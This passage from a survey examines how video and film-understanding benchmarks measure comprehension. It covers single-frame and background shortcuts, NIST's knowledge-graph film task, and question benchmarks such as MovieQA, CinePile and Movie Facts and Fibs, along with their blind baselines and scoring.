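The choice of frame matters because an arbitrary frame may be blurred or show nothing relevant. On MSR-VTT-MC, which tests picking the right caption from five, CLIP scored 84.8% with a single frame and no learned method for choosing it. The probe scored 93.2% when it could choose from 16 frames, compared with 92.1% for the best full video model in Buch and colleagues' comparison. On How2QA, which has questions about instructional videos, the probe scored 65.1%, compared with 60.9% for the previous best. Some of those questions ask for a count, and one frame showing all the items was often enough to answer them.

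NExT-QA was a harder case because it was designed to test understanding of causes and time. The probe scored 49.2%, while a video model given the same CLIP data plus motion information scored 50.4%. Many "how" and "why" questions needed only the right frame. For example, one frame showing a child on a tricycle is enough to answer how the child is moving around.

The probe's results show that a system can answer without comparing an earlier moment with a later one. They don't show that any single frame would be enough, because the probe looks at several frames before choosing one. Buch and colleagues also used the probe to pick out the NExT-QA questions that one frame could not settle. The probe scored 20.2% on those questions, no better than guessing, partly because its own failures helped to select them. A video model's score of 44.1% on the same questions is more informative, because it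 shows that some of the benchmark does require the video.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, restricted training instead, giving their model one random frame from a video at each step. At test time the model received 12 or more frames, but it had never learned to relate one frame to another. On DiDeMo, a collection of Flickr videos, the first video it returned for a text query was the right one 47.4% of the time, compared with 42.8% for another model trained with 64 frames per video.

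A second version of the model was trained on four frames and had extra layers for relating them. It scored only 1.8 points higher on DiDeMo, at 49.2%. But when the queries were Something-Something templates, with the names of the objects removed, it scored 77.0%, compared with 42.0% for the first version. The DiDeMo scores had barely reflected the first version's weakness with motion.

Neither paper tested action labels directly, but they show that replacing labels with sentences doesn't remove the shortcut, even when the sentence is a "why" question.

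### Whether newer models still rely on the scene

People use the background too. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) showed 28 people clips of 50 actions and gave them five answers to choose from. Participants were right 98% of the time with the full clips, 94% when only the body was visible and 76% when only the background was. A standard image network trained on the full clips scored 52.5%, 20% and 40% in the same three conditions, where guessing would score 20%. The network's fault was that it had learned almost nothing it could use from the body alone, not that it used the background.

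Using the same footage, the researchers gave bodies and backgrounds separate processing streams and trained each stream to name the action by itself. Accuracy rose to 62.5% on bodies alone and 66.3% on the full clips. Under ordinary training, the network had not needed to learn about bodies because it could identify many actions from the background.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested a wider range of models on clips in which the background suggests the wrong action. Each clip shows a person from one video pasted onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. A conventional classifier named the person's action in 11.7% of clips and the action the background suggested in 26.2%. The background misled models most when it was associated with only one activity. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP answered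 "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time.

Vision-language models did better but still often chose the background's action. With five answers to choose from, InternVL3-78B, a large open-weight model, chose the person's action in 45.7% of clips and the background's in 48.4%, compared with 35.8% and 55.4% for the conventional classifier. When given more frames, InternVL3 chose the person's action more often and the background's less often. Larger versions of the model answered correctly more often but chose the background's action no less often.

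A model's benchmark score can fall when it stops relying on the scene. Zhou and colleagues trained one classifier on full clips from 50 Kinetics classes and another on the same clips with everything but the people removed. On the pasted clips, the second classifier named the person's action 23.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the first. On ordinary Kinetics clips, it scored only 23.5%, compared with 49.9%. Pasted clips look odd, and in ordinary life it is sensible to expect basketball on a basketball court, but a developer who chose between the two classifiers by their Kinetics scores would pick the one that is worse at recognising what the person is doing.

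That trade-off is not inevitable. Models that received both the full clip and the cut-out person improved slightly on both tests.

More recent work suggests that a model can also have information about motion and fail to use it. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a vision-language model on the usual mixture of captions and questions, then tested it on videos in which the same clip plays twice. They asked the model whether one copy played faster than the other, slower, or at the same speed. It was right 33.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, but a simple classifier predicted the answer from the output of the model's video encoder with 86.7% accuracy.

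Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training text. A caption or question mentions only a few features of a clip, and most of them can be recognised without following any change, so training does little to teach the language model to use the rest. To address this, they reversed, mirrored or changed the speed of existing clips, so that the right answer changed while the scenery stayed the same, much as in the action groups in Something-Something. After training with such clips, the model answered 92.8% of the speed questions correctly.

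This experiment used a model with about two billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. But it shows that a model can learn a shortcut from its training material and use it to answer, even when its encoder has captured the motion.

### Two faults with different remedies

The shortcut and the narrow label are separate faults. The shortcut makes a benchmark a poor measure even of action recognition, the skill it is meant to test. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant easiness. Researchers can reduce it with better footage, for example by filming the same object in several similar actions or filming people in unexpected places.

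The narrow label is a case of construct underrepresentation, which better footage doesn't fix. If a system identified every hug in a film from body movement alone, its score would measure hug recognition very well, but it wouldn't show whether the system could tell that the woman had called the police.

Fixing one fault can leave the other in place or even make it worse. Something-Something tests motion better than Kinetics does, but its clips are further from any story, since they mostly show hands moving household objects. NExT-QA has questions about causes, not just labels, but a model could answer many of them from a single frame.

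An action in a film often matters to the plot because it doesn't suit its setting, such as a fight at a wedding or a proposal in a hospital ward. A system that guesses actions from their settings is most likely to fail on these scenes, and its average score on ordinary clips would hardly reflect those failures.

The "pretending" templates come closest to deception in any of these datasets. To label these clips correctly, a system has to notice that a hand appeared to leave an object behind but then took it away. In a film, a character might pretend to leave a letter for someone in this way. To understand that scene, a system would also have to know whose letter it was, who was watching, and what that person now wrongly believed.

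## Testing a whole film with a graph of its characters and relations

In 2020, Curtis and colleagues criticised component tasks and proposed a replacement that covers a whole film. In their test, people watch the film and draw a knowledge graph of it, a network whose nodes are characters, places and other entities and whose labelled links are the relations between them. A system then has to answer questions based on the graph. Working out that one character is another's mentor, for example, usually requires information from more than one shot.

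The test became known as Deep Video Understanding. It ran as a challenge at the ACM Multimedia conference from 2020, and NIST included it in TRECVID in 2022 and 2023.

### From a film to a graph

The pilot dataset, High-Level Video Understanding, had ten films totalling about 11 hours. The shortest was *Super Hero*, at 18 minutes, and the longest was a 106-minute version of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. All ten had Creative Commons licences, so NIST could share them with research teams. Curtis and colleagues looked for self-contained stories with clear characters, relations and events. This makes the graphs easier to draw, but it also favours stories that a graph can describe.

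Annotators had to watch each film at least twice. They used the first viewing to learn the plot and the main characters, and drew the graph during the second. They picked relations from a list that included "child of", "friend of" and "apprentice of", and could add a new one if nothing fitted. They also saved pictures of the characters and noted the main actions and events behind each relationship.

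In later editions, annotators also drew a graph of every scene, recording the place, the people, what they did to each other and in what order, and any strong emotional states. All this took about 20 hours per film, according to Awad and colleagues. The 14 training films released in 2022 had 621 scenes, 650 relationships and 2,491 interactions.

Software turned the graphs into questions, and NIST staff removed duplicates and poor questions by hand. Each team received the whole film, labeled pictures of its main characters and places, and the lists of relations and interactions that the annotators used.

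### Questions about the whole film

Curtis and colleagues explain their three kinds of question with a graph of the animated sitcom *The Simpsons*.

One kind hides a node and asks the system to fill it in. If X is married to Marge and is a friend of Lenny, then X is Homer. If Y volunteers at the church and is a neighbour of X, then Y is Ned Flanders. The system gives a ranked list of candidates for each blank, and its score for that blank is 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. The mean of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank. Suppose a question has three blanks, and the system ranks the right answers second, first and fourth:

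mean reciprocal rank = (1/2 + 1 + 1/4) / 3 = 7/12 = 0.58

Only one of the system's three first choices was right, so its accuracy would be 0.33. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit for near misses, so it also rewards guessing. A system that ranked ten characters at random would average 0.29.

Another kind of question is multiple choice, scored by the share answered correctly. To find how many children Marge has, a system can count the "parent of" links that start from her. Curtis and colleagues give the answer as two, Bart and Lisa, but in the series Marge has a third child, Maggie, whom their graph omits. This is only an illustration, but a system that correctly answered three would be marked wrong. The questions measure agreement with the annotators' graph, so any error or omission in the graph makes them a worse test of understanding.

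The most demanding kind asks for every path through the graph from one character to another. Superintendent Chalmers, who oversees the local schools, has no direct link to Homer's friend Lenny. Curtis and colleagues list three shortest routes between them:

- Chalmers supervises Principal Skinner, who attends the same church as Homer, who is a friend of Lenny.
- Chalmers is superintendent at Springfield Elementary, where Bart studies. Bart is Homer's child, and Homer is a friend of Lenny.
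- The last route is the same, with Lisa in place of Bart.

Precision is the share of the submitted paths that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid paths that the system found. F1 combines the two and is low if either one is low, so a system can't do well by submitting every path it can think of. Suppose the three routes above were the only valid ones, and a system submitted four paths, of which two were valid:

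precision = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = 2/3 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

A path counts as correct only if every link in it is correct. If a system identified each link correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get a four-link path right only 41% of the time.

Path questions also depend heavily on what the annotators chose to include in the graph. In a sample question for the 2022 Deep Video Understanding Challenge, Chalmers attends the church too. Adding that link to the 2020 graph creates a route from Chalmers to the church to Homer to Lenny, which is shorter than any of the three above. The organisers dropped path questions from the 2023 challenge, and the TRECVID version never included them.

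Graph questions avoid the role-reversal problem in caption grading, because "child of" and "parent of" are separate answers and a system that picks the wrong one gets no credit.

### Questions about single scenes

The ACM challenge in 2022 and 2023 also had five kinds of question about scenes. TRECVID used two of them in 2022 and four in 2023. They ask a system to:

- find the scene that contains a given set of interactions, such as ordering, explaining and threatening
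- find the person in a scene who has certain attributes and interactions (the kind that TRECVID left out)
- name the next or previous interaction between two people, such as what Nelson did to Bart just before hitting him
- match a written description, such as "Homer shouts at the TV", to the right scene
- choose a label for the scene's "sentiment", although the sample options, which include "fight", "travel" and "dressing", are mostly situations

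Shuffling the shots could change the answer to the question about Nelson, which is that he yelled at Bart. It wouldn't affect most of the questions about the whole film. For example, Bart is Homer's child whatever order the shots are in. Order therefore matters most in the questions that cover the least of the story, although some questions that depend on order cover more of it. In one sample, Homer talks to Marge in scene 7, and the system has to say what happens next between them in scene 19.

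In 2022 the challenge also asked systems to support some answers with a scene number or a start and end time. Judges checked this evidence separately, and it didn't affect the official scores. A system could therefore get full marks for a correct answer based on the wrong scene.

### How teams built their graphs

Most teams chained together the kinds of component that earlier benchmarks had tested one at a time. Guo (2022), in *WHU-NERCMS @ TRECVID 2022*, sets out the steps in Wuhan University's system:

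1. It divided the film into scenes, transcribed the speech with YouTube's automatic subtitles, and cut the scenes into clips at the subtitle times.
2. It found faces, matched them to a database of the characters and tracked each person. A separate image network recognised the place.
3. It turned the words, the footage and each pair of people into numbers.
4. A trained network used these numbers to choose an interaction for each pair in each clip. It then averaged over the clips to choose a lasting relation, such as "friend of".
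5. It stored the results in a graph database and searched that for the answers.

A mistake at any step carries over into the next. If the system misses a face, it records no interactions for that person in the clip, and the graph may lack a link. The network that labels interactions can also introduce many errors. Guo's totals for the 92-minute drama *Calloused Hands* include 932 kisses and 4,176 arguments. The system may have counted some moments several times, once for each pair of people, but a rate of about ten kisses a minute suggests that many labels were wrong.

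Dublin City University relied even more directly on action recognition. In *DCU ADAPT at TRECVID 2022*, Potyagalova and Jones describe running ready-made action recognisers on short segments, then finding the closest match or synonym in NIST's list of interactions. For questions about the whole film, they planned to combine the actions and characters into captions and build a graph from the text. They didn't finish clarifying the relations in the graph, and the results were too poor to submit.

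By 2023 the Wuhan team had added a language model to its system. *WHU-NERCMS @ TRECVID 2023* (Li, 2023) describes how ChatGPT summarised each scene from captions and transcribed speech, then answered questions from the list of summaries. ChatGPT also ruled out unlikely options before the system searched the graph.

One of Li's examples is a multiple-choice question about why Christopher went along on the family holiday in *Archipelago*, a British drama. ChatGPT answered that he is William's brother. The correct option was that he is a painter who gives the family lessons.

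*Query-aware Long Video Localization and Relation Discrimination for Deep Video Understanding* (Xu, Wei and Wu, 2023) describes a system that started from the question and didn't build a graph of the film. It picked the frames most likely to show the character mentioned in the question, then used those frames and the nearby subtitles to score that character's possible relations with everyone else in view. Xu, Wei and Wu assumed that people who interact usually appear in the same frame. The system came first on the fill-in questions in the 2023 ACM challenge, so even the questions closest to the original idea did not require a system to represent the whole film.

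### Scores in 2022 and 2023

Thirteen teams registered for the TRECVID task in 2022, but only three submitted runs. The test used six little-known licensed films. The table combines the results listed by Guo with those listed by Potyagalova and Jones.

| Run | Questions about the whole film | Questions about scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University and Graphen, run 1 | 38.7% | 15.8% |
| Columbia University and Graphen, run 2 | 40.3% | 11.6% |
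| Dublin City University | not submitted | 15.3% |
| Wuhan University, run 1 | 28.9% | 11.1% |
| Wuhan University, run 2 | 9.6% | 3.1% |

Wuhan's run 1 used a model trained on data that the team had labelled itself. Run 2 used an existing model for recognising interactions and relations, and scored about a third as much as run 1.

The best scene score may be little better than guessing. The sample questions about the next or previous interaction have six options, so guessing would get about 17% of them right. Guessing the right scene is harder, because a film has dozens. The scores are also based on few questions. Dublin earned 11 points out of 72, and Columbia's better run earned 11.35.

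All four runs that answered both sets of questions did better on the whole film than on the scenes, and Awad and colleagues concluded that the questions about the whole film were easier. A holistic question can be easier even though it covers more video, because the evidence may recur. A friendship may show in twenty scenes, so a system can miss it in most of them and still find it in the rest. An interaction happens once, and the system has to distinguish it from others that look similar. Li mentions "talks to", "ask" and "yell at" as labels that are hard to distinguish.

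In 2023, two of the five registered teams finished. *TRECVID 2023 Deep Video Understanding Task Overview*, by Curtis and Awad, gives the total length of the five test films as about 7.5 hours. The next table shows the median scores from Awad and colleagues and Wuhan's overall scores from Li.

| Type of question | Median | Wuhan University |
|---|---|---|
| Whole film: fill in the graph | just above 0.6 | 0.596 |
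| Whole film: multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.437 |
| Scenes: interactions | 0.29 | 0.268 |
| Scenes: descriptions and "sentiment" | 0.36 | 0.512 |

The questions about the whole film again had higher scores overall, but only because of the fill-in questions. The median score on multiple-choice questions about the whole film was almost the same as for interactions, and lower than for matching descriptions and choosing "sentiment" labels.

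The fill-in questions also use a different metric, mean reciprocal rank, which gives credit for correct second and third guesses. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Xu and colleagues counted only their system's first choices, it was right on 60% of the fill-in questions but only 37.75% of the multiple-choice questions.

A fill-in question is easier partly because it can contain many clues. The sample question about Homer lists his wife, two children, two friends, his job at the power plant and the bar where he drinks. A system that recognised only one or two of these relations might still identify him.

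The multiple-choice questions also became harder. Xu and colleagues note that most of the 2022 questions they checked their system on were about how two characters were related, while more of the 2023 test questions began with "what", "who" or "why". People wrote some of the 2023 questions without limiting themselves to NIST's list of relations, and Awad and colleagues suggest this may be why scores were low. That freedom also makes these questions a better test of following a story than those software generated from the graph.

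All these comparisons are uncertain because the samples are small. The 2023 ACM challenge used the same five films and had only 20 fill-in questions, four per film, so the winning 60% came from 12 right answers, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Results also varied widely between films: Wuhan's accuracy on next and previous interactions was 62.5% for *Archipelago* and zero for *Littlerock*.

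### What the graph leaves out

Software can grade a graph question without a human judge or a language model, and two laboratories that submit the same answers will get the same score. This is an advantage over caption grading, but NIST had to restrict the possible answers to get it.

Curtis and colleagues let annotators add relations, but a system had to choose from the finished list. Some labels on it are crude. In the example list, "is not liked by" is the inverse of "ambivalent of", although people can have mixed feelings about someone they like. A system that described such a relationship accurately in its own words could not submit that description as its answer.

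The task is also easier because the teams received names and pictures of the main characters at the start. A viewer normally has to work out who matters in a film and whether the stranger in one scene is the brother from another. Some of the names also reveal relations, as in the questions Li quotes about "Rabbi Brookstein" and a character called only "Co-Worker".

ChatGPT could rule out some options because certain relations are implausible for certain people, so part of the score may come from general knowledge. A blind baseline, the score a model gets from the question and answer options without seeing the video, would show how much. The TRECVID overviews don't report one.

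Xu and colleagues tested their system on a version of the films with visual noise. Its score fell from 60% to 50% on the fill-in questions, a difference of two answers, and from 37.75% to 34.44% on multiple choice. They attribute the limited drop partly to training on noisy images and partly to the system's reliance on text rather than visual cues. The results are encouraging for robustness, but they also suggest that a system could answer many of the questions with little visual information. Relying on dialogue is fair because it is part of a film, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether a system can follow what a film shows but nobody mentions.

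The most serious gap in this test is how relations change. A relation such as "parent of" usually holds for a whole film, but stories are often about relations that don't last. In a graph of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, the label for Wade and Logan might be "friends" or "colleagues". A system could give the right label without knowing that Wade made a promise he wasn't sure he could keep, or that Logan believed him.

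The scene graphs come closer because they record emotional states and the order of interactions. But none of the question types that TRECVID generated from the graphs covered emotional states. If Wade's promise and his later admission both appeared as "talks to", the graph would not show the conflict between them.

People can write questions about motives, but a "why" question may require little understanding of them. The answer to the question about Christopher is his job, so a system could get it right by identifying his role, without understanding why anyone invited him.

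Larger graphs could solve some of these problems. Annotators could record when each relation holds and what each character knows, and link a promise to the moment someone breaks it. With each addition, annotation would take more than the 20 hours per film that NIST already spent, and annotators would have more to disagree about.

### What replaced it

Awad and colleagues doubted that the task could continue in 2024 with so few teams unless NIST changed the questions or found a related task that more people would enter. Curtis and Awad recommended new tasks on "multimodal understanding of long videos".

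TRECVID had no task on whole films in 2024. Its four tasks were searching for shots with free-text queries, captioning, detecting activities in surveillance footage, and answering questions about medical videos. The 2025 question-answering pilot on 30-second videos attracted more teams than the film task had. Awad and colleagues report that seven teams entered the version with written answers and five entered the multiple-choice version, while two teams finished the film task in its last year.

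Systems did best on the pilot's questions about time and order. They did worse on questions about counting, common sense, and interactions between people and objects.

The plans for 2026 included films again, but only as excerpts. The task instructions in NIST's *Video Question Answering (VQA)* set aside about 20 to 25% of the test for scenes from licensed films, averaging one to two minutes and lasting at most about six. A six-minute excerpt from *Deadpool & Wolverine* could not include both Wade's assurance to Logan and his admission 26 minutes later. The rest of the test would still be short online videos. NIST's *Schedule* set the answer-writing deadline for 10 August and the release of the multiple-choice test for a week later.

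## Testing a whole film with questions and true-or-false claims

Questions in ordinary language can be about anything in a film, including a motive or a lie, which removes the main restriction of NIST's graphs. But a system may be able to answer them without following the film, either because the wording reveals the answer or because the plot is famous. Many later tests were designed to fix one of these faults.

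### MovieQA

*MovieQA* (Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) has 14,944 questions about 408 films. Each question has one right answer and four wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%. It includes video for only 140 of the films, in clips averaging 203 seconds rather than as whole films.

Annotators worked from Wikipedia plot summaries rather than the films, reading one paragraph at a time and writing questions with correct answers. Other annotators then saw the paragraph and question and added four wrong options, which were either misleading facts from the same paragraph or common-sense guesses. Tapaswi and colleagues chose this method because giving annotators video was difficult and expensive. It also led annotators to ask about the story, for example why Forrest Gump sets out on a three-year run.

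Tapaswi and colleagues checked whether people could guess the answers. People who saw only the question and the options got 27.6% right, or 24.7% excluding questions that revealed which film they were about. Always picking the longest option scored 25.3%. These results suggested that the questions were hard to answer without the story.

The first systems did poorly, even with subtitles. The better of two systems scored 23.1% from video alone and 38.0% from subtitles alone. Adding video to the subtitles lowered its score to 34.2%.

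### Half the answers without the films

Four years later, Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, answered about half the questions with a very simple system that used no video, subtitles or script. It worked in three steps:

1. It learned a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word in the Wikipedia plot summaries of the films in MovieQA. Words that often appear near each other get similar vectors.
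2. It averaged the vectors of the words in the question, and did the same for each option.
3. It chose the option whose average was most similar to the question's, after an adjustment learned from the training questions.

One question about *Forrest Gump* mentions Chinese teams. In the film's plot summary, "ping pong" appears shortly before "Chinese teams", and no other answer option appears near those words. The system therefore picks ping pong, though its only information about what happens in the film is which words occur together.

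The next table shows how its accuracy on the validation questions depended on the text it learned from.

| Text used to learn the word vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plots of the training and validation films | 49.9% |
| Plots of the validation films only | 42.0% |
| Google News | 20.3% |
| Plots of the training films only | 19.3% |
| Plots of films outside both sets | 18.2% |

The system did no better than guessing unless it had learned from the plots of the films in the test, so general knowledge of how films tend to go did not help it. Its score is not quite a blind baseline, because it had processed the summaries that annotators used to write the questions. But the word vectors that came with MovieQA also drew on those summaries, so other teams' systems had some of the same advantage.

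Jasani and colleagues also put their vectors into a leading system that could use the films. It scored 50.0% with only the questions and answer options, 50.7% with video added, and 48.9% with video and subtitles added. With these vectors, a system's score on the benchmark was little evidence of whether it had used the film.

Having annotators watch the video fixes only part of this problem. The annotators for TVQA, a set of questions about short clips from television series, watched the clips. Jasani and colleagues found that learning word vectors from the show's subtitles gave no advantage on TVQA, but a model could still answer about 40% of the questions from the text of the question and options alone.

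The easiest questions to guess are often the ones that matter most for a story. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) grouped a language model's blind answers by the first word of the question. On MovieQA, the model scored more than ten percentage points higher on "why" and "how" questions than on "what", "who" and "where" questions. The paper attributes this to the greater complexity of answers to "why" and "how" questions, which leaves more clues for a model to exploit. A blind baseline is therefore more important for interpreting a good score on questions about motives than a good score on questions about names and places.

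### Films that models have not read about

Large language models have made the problem worse, because their training text probably includes summaries, reviews and subtitles of most well-known films. *Long Story Short* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on MovieQA questions, giving them only the film's title. Scores ranged from 10.2% to 79.2%, and the models with the most general knowledge did best.

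They then tested how much of this came from recognising the film. GPT-4 scored 71.3% with the title, 53.9% without it, and 31.4% when the researchers also replaced the characters' names with placeholders. In another test, a model scored 36.3% without a title and 20.3% with the title of a different commercial film, presumably because it recalled the wrong plot.

Ghermi and colleagues responded with a benchmark of amateur short films from YouTube and Vimeo. Its test set, SF20K-Test, has 95 films averaging 12.7 minutes. Ten people watched the films in full and wrote 979 questions, which systems must answer in their own words. No model scored above 24.0% when given only a film's title.

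A language model, GPT-4.1-nano, marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with one a person wrote. To check the marking, people ranked 128 pairs of answers by accuracy. The model's marks agreed with their rankings 76.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU, which measures word overlap. The model still disagrees with people often enough that a difference of a point or two between systems means little.

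People who watched the films scored 91.7% on roughly half the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the models with 59.3% on the full set, followed by GPT-5 with 56.2%. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap of about 32 points may not hold for newer models.

The most useful result for judging the benchmark itself comes from an experiment with how much of the film a model could use at once. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, answered each question under three conditions:

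| What the model received at one time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shot | 22.3% |
| Ten shots | 25.1% |
| The whole film | 49.5% |

In the first two conditions, the model gave a separate answer for every shot or group of shots, and a language model chose the most probable one. A poor choice would lower the score even if one of the answers was right. Still, accuracy nearly doubled between ten shots and the whole film, so many of the questions probably depend on more than one scene. MovieQA never passed a check of this kind.

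The questions also require both pictures and speech. GPT-5 scored 28.6% from frames, 37.7% from subtitles and 56.2% from both.

Short films limit how much a model has to remember. A twelve-minute film can contain a lie and its discovery but has room for few subplots, and the two events are much closer together than Wade's promise to Logan and its consequences, which are 77 minutes apart. The films' obscurity is also temporary, because the films and questions are public and later models may train on them.

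### Large sets written by language models

Paying people to watch films and write questions is slow, so SF20K-Test has fewer than a thousand questions. Language models can write hundreds of thousands if they have a text description of each video.

*CinePile* (2024) based its questions on dialogue and on audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. GPT-4 and Gemini used both to write about 305,000 five-option questions on 9,396 film clips. The test set has 4,941 questions on 148 clips. The tested systems receive the video and the dialogue but not the narration.

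The researchers also tried to remove questions that a model could answer without the clip, such as one that asks for the colour of a pink house. They gave three language models only the questions and options, and flagged the questions that several models got right. Another language model then answered each flagged question and explained its answer, and the question writer used the explanation to remove the clue. The model and the writer repeated this up to five times per question, which repaired about 90% of the flagged questions. The researchers dropped the rest from the test set.

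Dialogue alone was not enough to answer most of the remaining questions. On a subset of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.7% with video and subtitles and 34.5% with subtitles only. On the full test it scored 60.1%, the best of the 2024 models. Human participants scored 73.2%, and the researchers, who could rewatch the clips, scored 86%. Gemini scored lowest on questions about time and order, at 46.7%.

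*CinePile* handles blind guessing more thoroughly than MovieQA did, but its clips average only 160 seconds. Each clip usually shows one major plot point, so the test measures understanding of a scene and gives little evidence of whether a model could connect that scene to one an hour later.

*InfiniBench* (Ataallah, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses much longer videos. It has 108,200 questions on 1,219 full television episodes and films that average 53 minutes. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions from transcripts and plot summaries. Nine annotators checked a 2.5% sample against the full videos and judged 92% of the sampled questions and answers correct.

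The questions cover nine skills, and some depend on the story much more than others. One question asks for the order in which Leonard, a character in *The Big Bang Theory*, changes his clothes during an episode. A system has to track Leonard through the whole episode to answer, but it doesn't need to know anything about the plot. The questions that depend most on the story are 806 "spoiler" questions from the film site IMDb, which ask about twists and endings.

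GPT-4o averaged 49.2% on the multiple-choice questions. It scored 82.4% on questions about a single part of the video but 23.4% on questions about the order of scene locations. A language model graded written answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-4o averaged 2.64 on the spoiler questions, its lowest score for any skill tested with written answers.

GPT-4o also beat Gemini 1.5 Flash overall, although it received at most 250 frames per video and Gemini could process the whole video. Ataallah and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have learned more about these films and shows in training. The 2025 version of *InfiniBench* also reports that models tend to rely on their training, but that full video and subtitles substantially improve their answers.

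To compare how strongly this kind of prior knowledge affects several benchmarks, Ghermi and colleagues measured how much a model's title-only score rises for each extra point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The increase was 1.07 points on MovieQA, 0.55 on TVQA, 0.42 on InfiniBench, 0.37 on CinePile and 0.17 on SF20K-Test. The two large sets are therefore less exposed to prior knowledge than MovieQA but more exposed than SF20K-Test, the set of amateur films.

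### Questions about motive and interpretation

Faure, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *MovieCORE* that most film benchmarks focus on "what" questions and neglect "how" and "why". Their benchmark has 4,930 questions on 986 clips of about ten minutes each. The questions require interpretation, such as explaining how a relationship develops and what motivates the people in it.

Language models wrote these questions too, without seeing the video. A vision-language model first answered eight standard questions about each clip, such as what its mood was and who the main characters were. Several language models then worked from those answers and existing information about the clip. One drafted questions, and others challenged the evidence, suggested deeper questions or proposed revisions. People checked only 150 of the results. If the first model misread a scene, its mistake could end up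 in both the question and the reference answer.

*MovieCORE* used GPT-4o-mini to grade systems' answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensiveness, depth, evidence and coherence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 4.13, and GPT-4o had 4.02. The contrast with easier questions is clearest for HERMES, a specialised long-video model. It correctly answered 78.6% of simple questions about the same clips, such as whether a scene takes place by day, but averaged 1.41 on *MovieCORE* without further training. The two sets of questions use different grading, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the score on simple questions clearly did not reveal the model's weakness on harder ones.

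An experiment by Faure and colleagues raises doubts about the grades. They had a model write five candidate answers to each question, and a small language model that could not see the video chose the best one. This raised the average score of a model called InstructBLIP from 2.63 to 3.29. Well-written answers may also be right more often, since the accuracy grade rose along with the others. But the grader may also give higher grades to answers that only sound thorough. A test of interpretation is especially vulnerable to this because it has no single right answer to check against.

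### Movie Facts and Fibs

True-or-false claims avoid the unintended clues in multiple-choice options and don't require a language model to judge the answers. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) uses such claims in Movie Facts and Fibs, a test on 53 complete films that average 88 minutes.

The films come from the Internet Archive, an online library, and are free to share. Zaranis and colleagues preferred older films with few user reviews, so that models would be less likely to know the plots. Twenty-six annotators watched the films and wrote pairs of claims. In each pair, one claim is true (the fact) and the other is a plausible falsehood (the fib), with as few words changed as possible. A pair about *Deadpool & Wolverine* might be:

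- When Wade promised that the TVA could repair Logan's world, he was not sure that it could.
- When Wade promised that the TVA could repair Logan's world, he was sure that it could.

Annotators had to choose events that a viewer would remember because they matter to the story. This excludes many of the details that automatic question generators pick out, such as the order of someone's clothes. Other annotators then watched the films, judged the claims from memory and commented on any that were ambiguous or too detailed. The team removed 104 pairs and kept 868. About half of the facts can be checked in a single scene, and the rest require several scenes or a general grasp of the film.

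A system judges each claim separately, without knowing how the claims are paired, and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly. Guessing is right half the time on each claim, so it earns credit for a quarter of the pairs.

### What scoring in pairs reveals

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, judged 79.8% of single claims correctly when it had frames and subtitles. If its errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, and it was equally accurate on facts and fibs, the share of pairs with both right would be

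0.798 × 0.798 = 0.637

or about 64%. Its actual score was 63.8%. The large drop from one figure to the other is therefore mostly arithmetic, and doesn't mean that the model found pairs especially difficult.

The two figures together also show how a system went wrong. One claim in each pair is true and the other false, so a system that gets exactly one right must have given the same verdict on both. Each such pair contributes half its claims to the single-claim accuracy:

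single-claim accuracy = share with both right + (share with one right) / 2

For Gemini, 79.8 = 63.8 + 32.0 / 2, so it gave the same verdict on both claims in 32% of the pairs. The table gives this percentage for people and three models, calculated from the scores that Zaranis and colleagues report.

| | Both right | Same verdict on both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 12.8% | 3.1% |
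| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 46.8% | 3.4% |
| Aria, without subtitles | 2.5% | 95.0% | 2.5% |

Results for Aria, an open-weight model, show why scoring in pairs matters. Aria judged 50% of claims correctly from video alone, about what guessing would achieve, but it gave the same verdict on both claims in a pair almost every time. A system that called every claim false would also score 50% on single claims but get no pairs right.

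Gemini and GPT-4o rarely accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. In most of the pairs they failed, they accepted both claims or rejected both. Zaranis and colleagues found that several models tended to reject both. In the Wade example, a model that did this would contradict itself by denying both that he was sure and that he was unsure.

### How people and models compared

The human score comes from 24 people. One person judged the claims for each film after watching it once, without taking notes. They judged 84.1% of pairs correctly, about 20 points more than Gemini, even though Gemini could consult the subtitles while judging each claim. But people had the soundtrack, which the models did not, and they might have remembered the first claim in a pair when they reached the second. The human score is also rough, because a single inattentive viewer would have lowered the score for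 a whole film.

The next table shows Gemini's scores with different information.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Frames and subtitles | 63.8% |
| Subtitles only | 58.9% |
| Title and year only | 45.4% |
| Frames only | 37.9% |
| A plot synopsis | 27.9% |

Adding frames to the subtitles raised Gemini's score by only 4.9 points. This suggests that most of its success came from reading the dialogue, so its score, like the scores on NIST's film questions, is a poor measure of whether a model can follow what a film shows without words.

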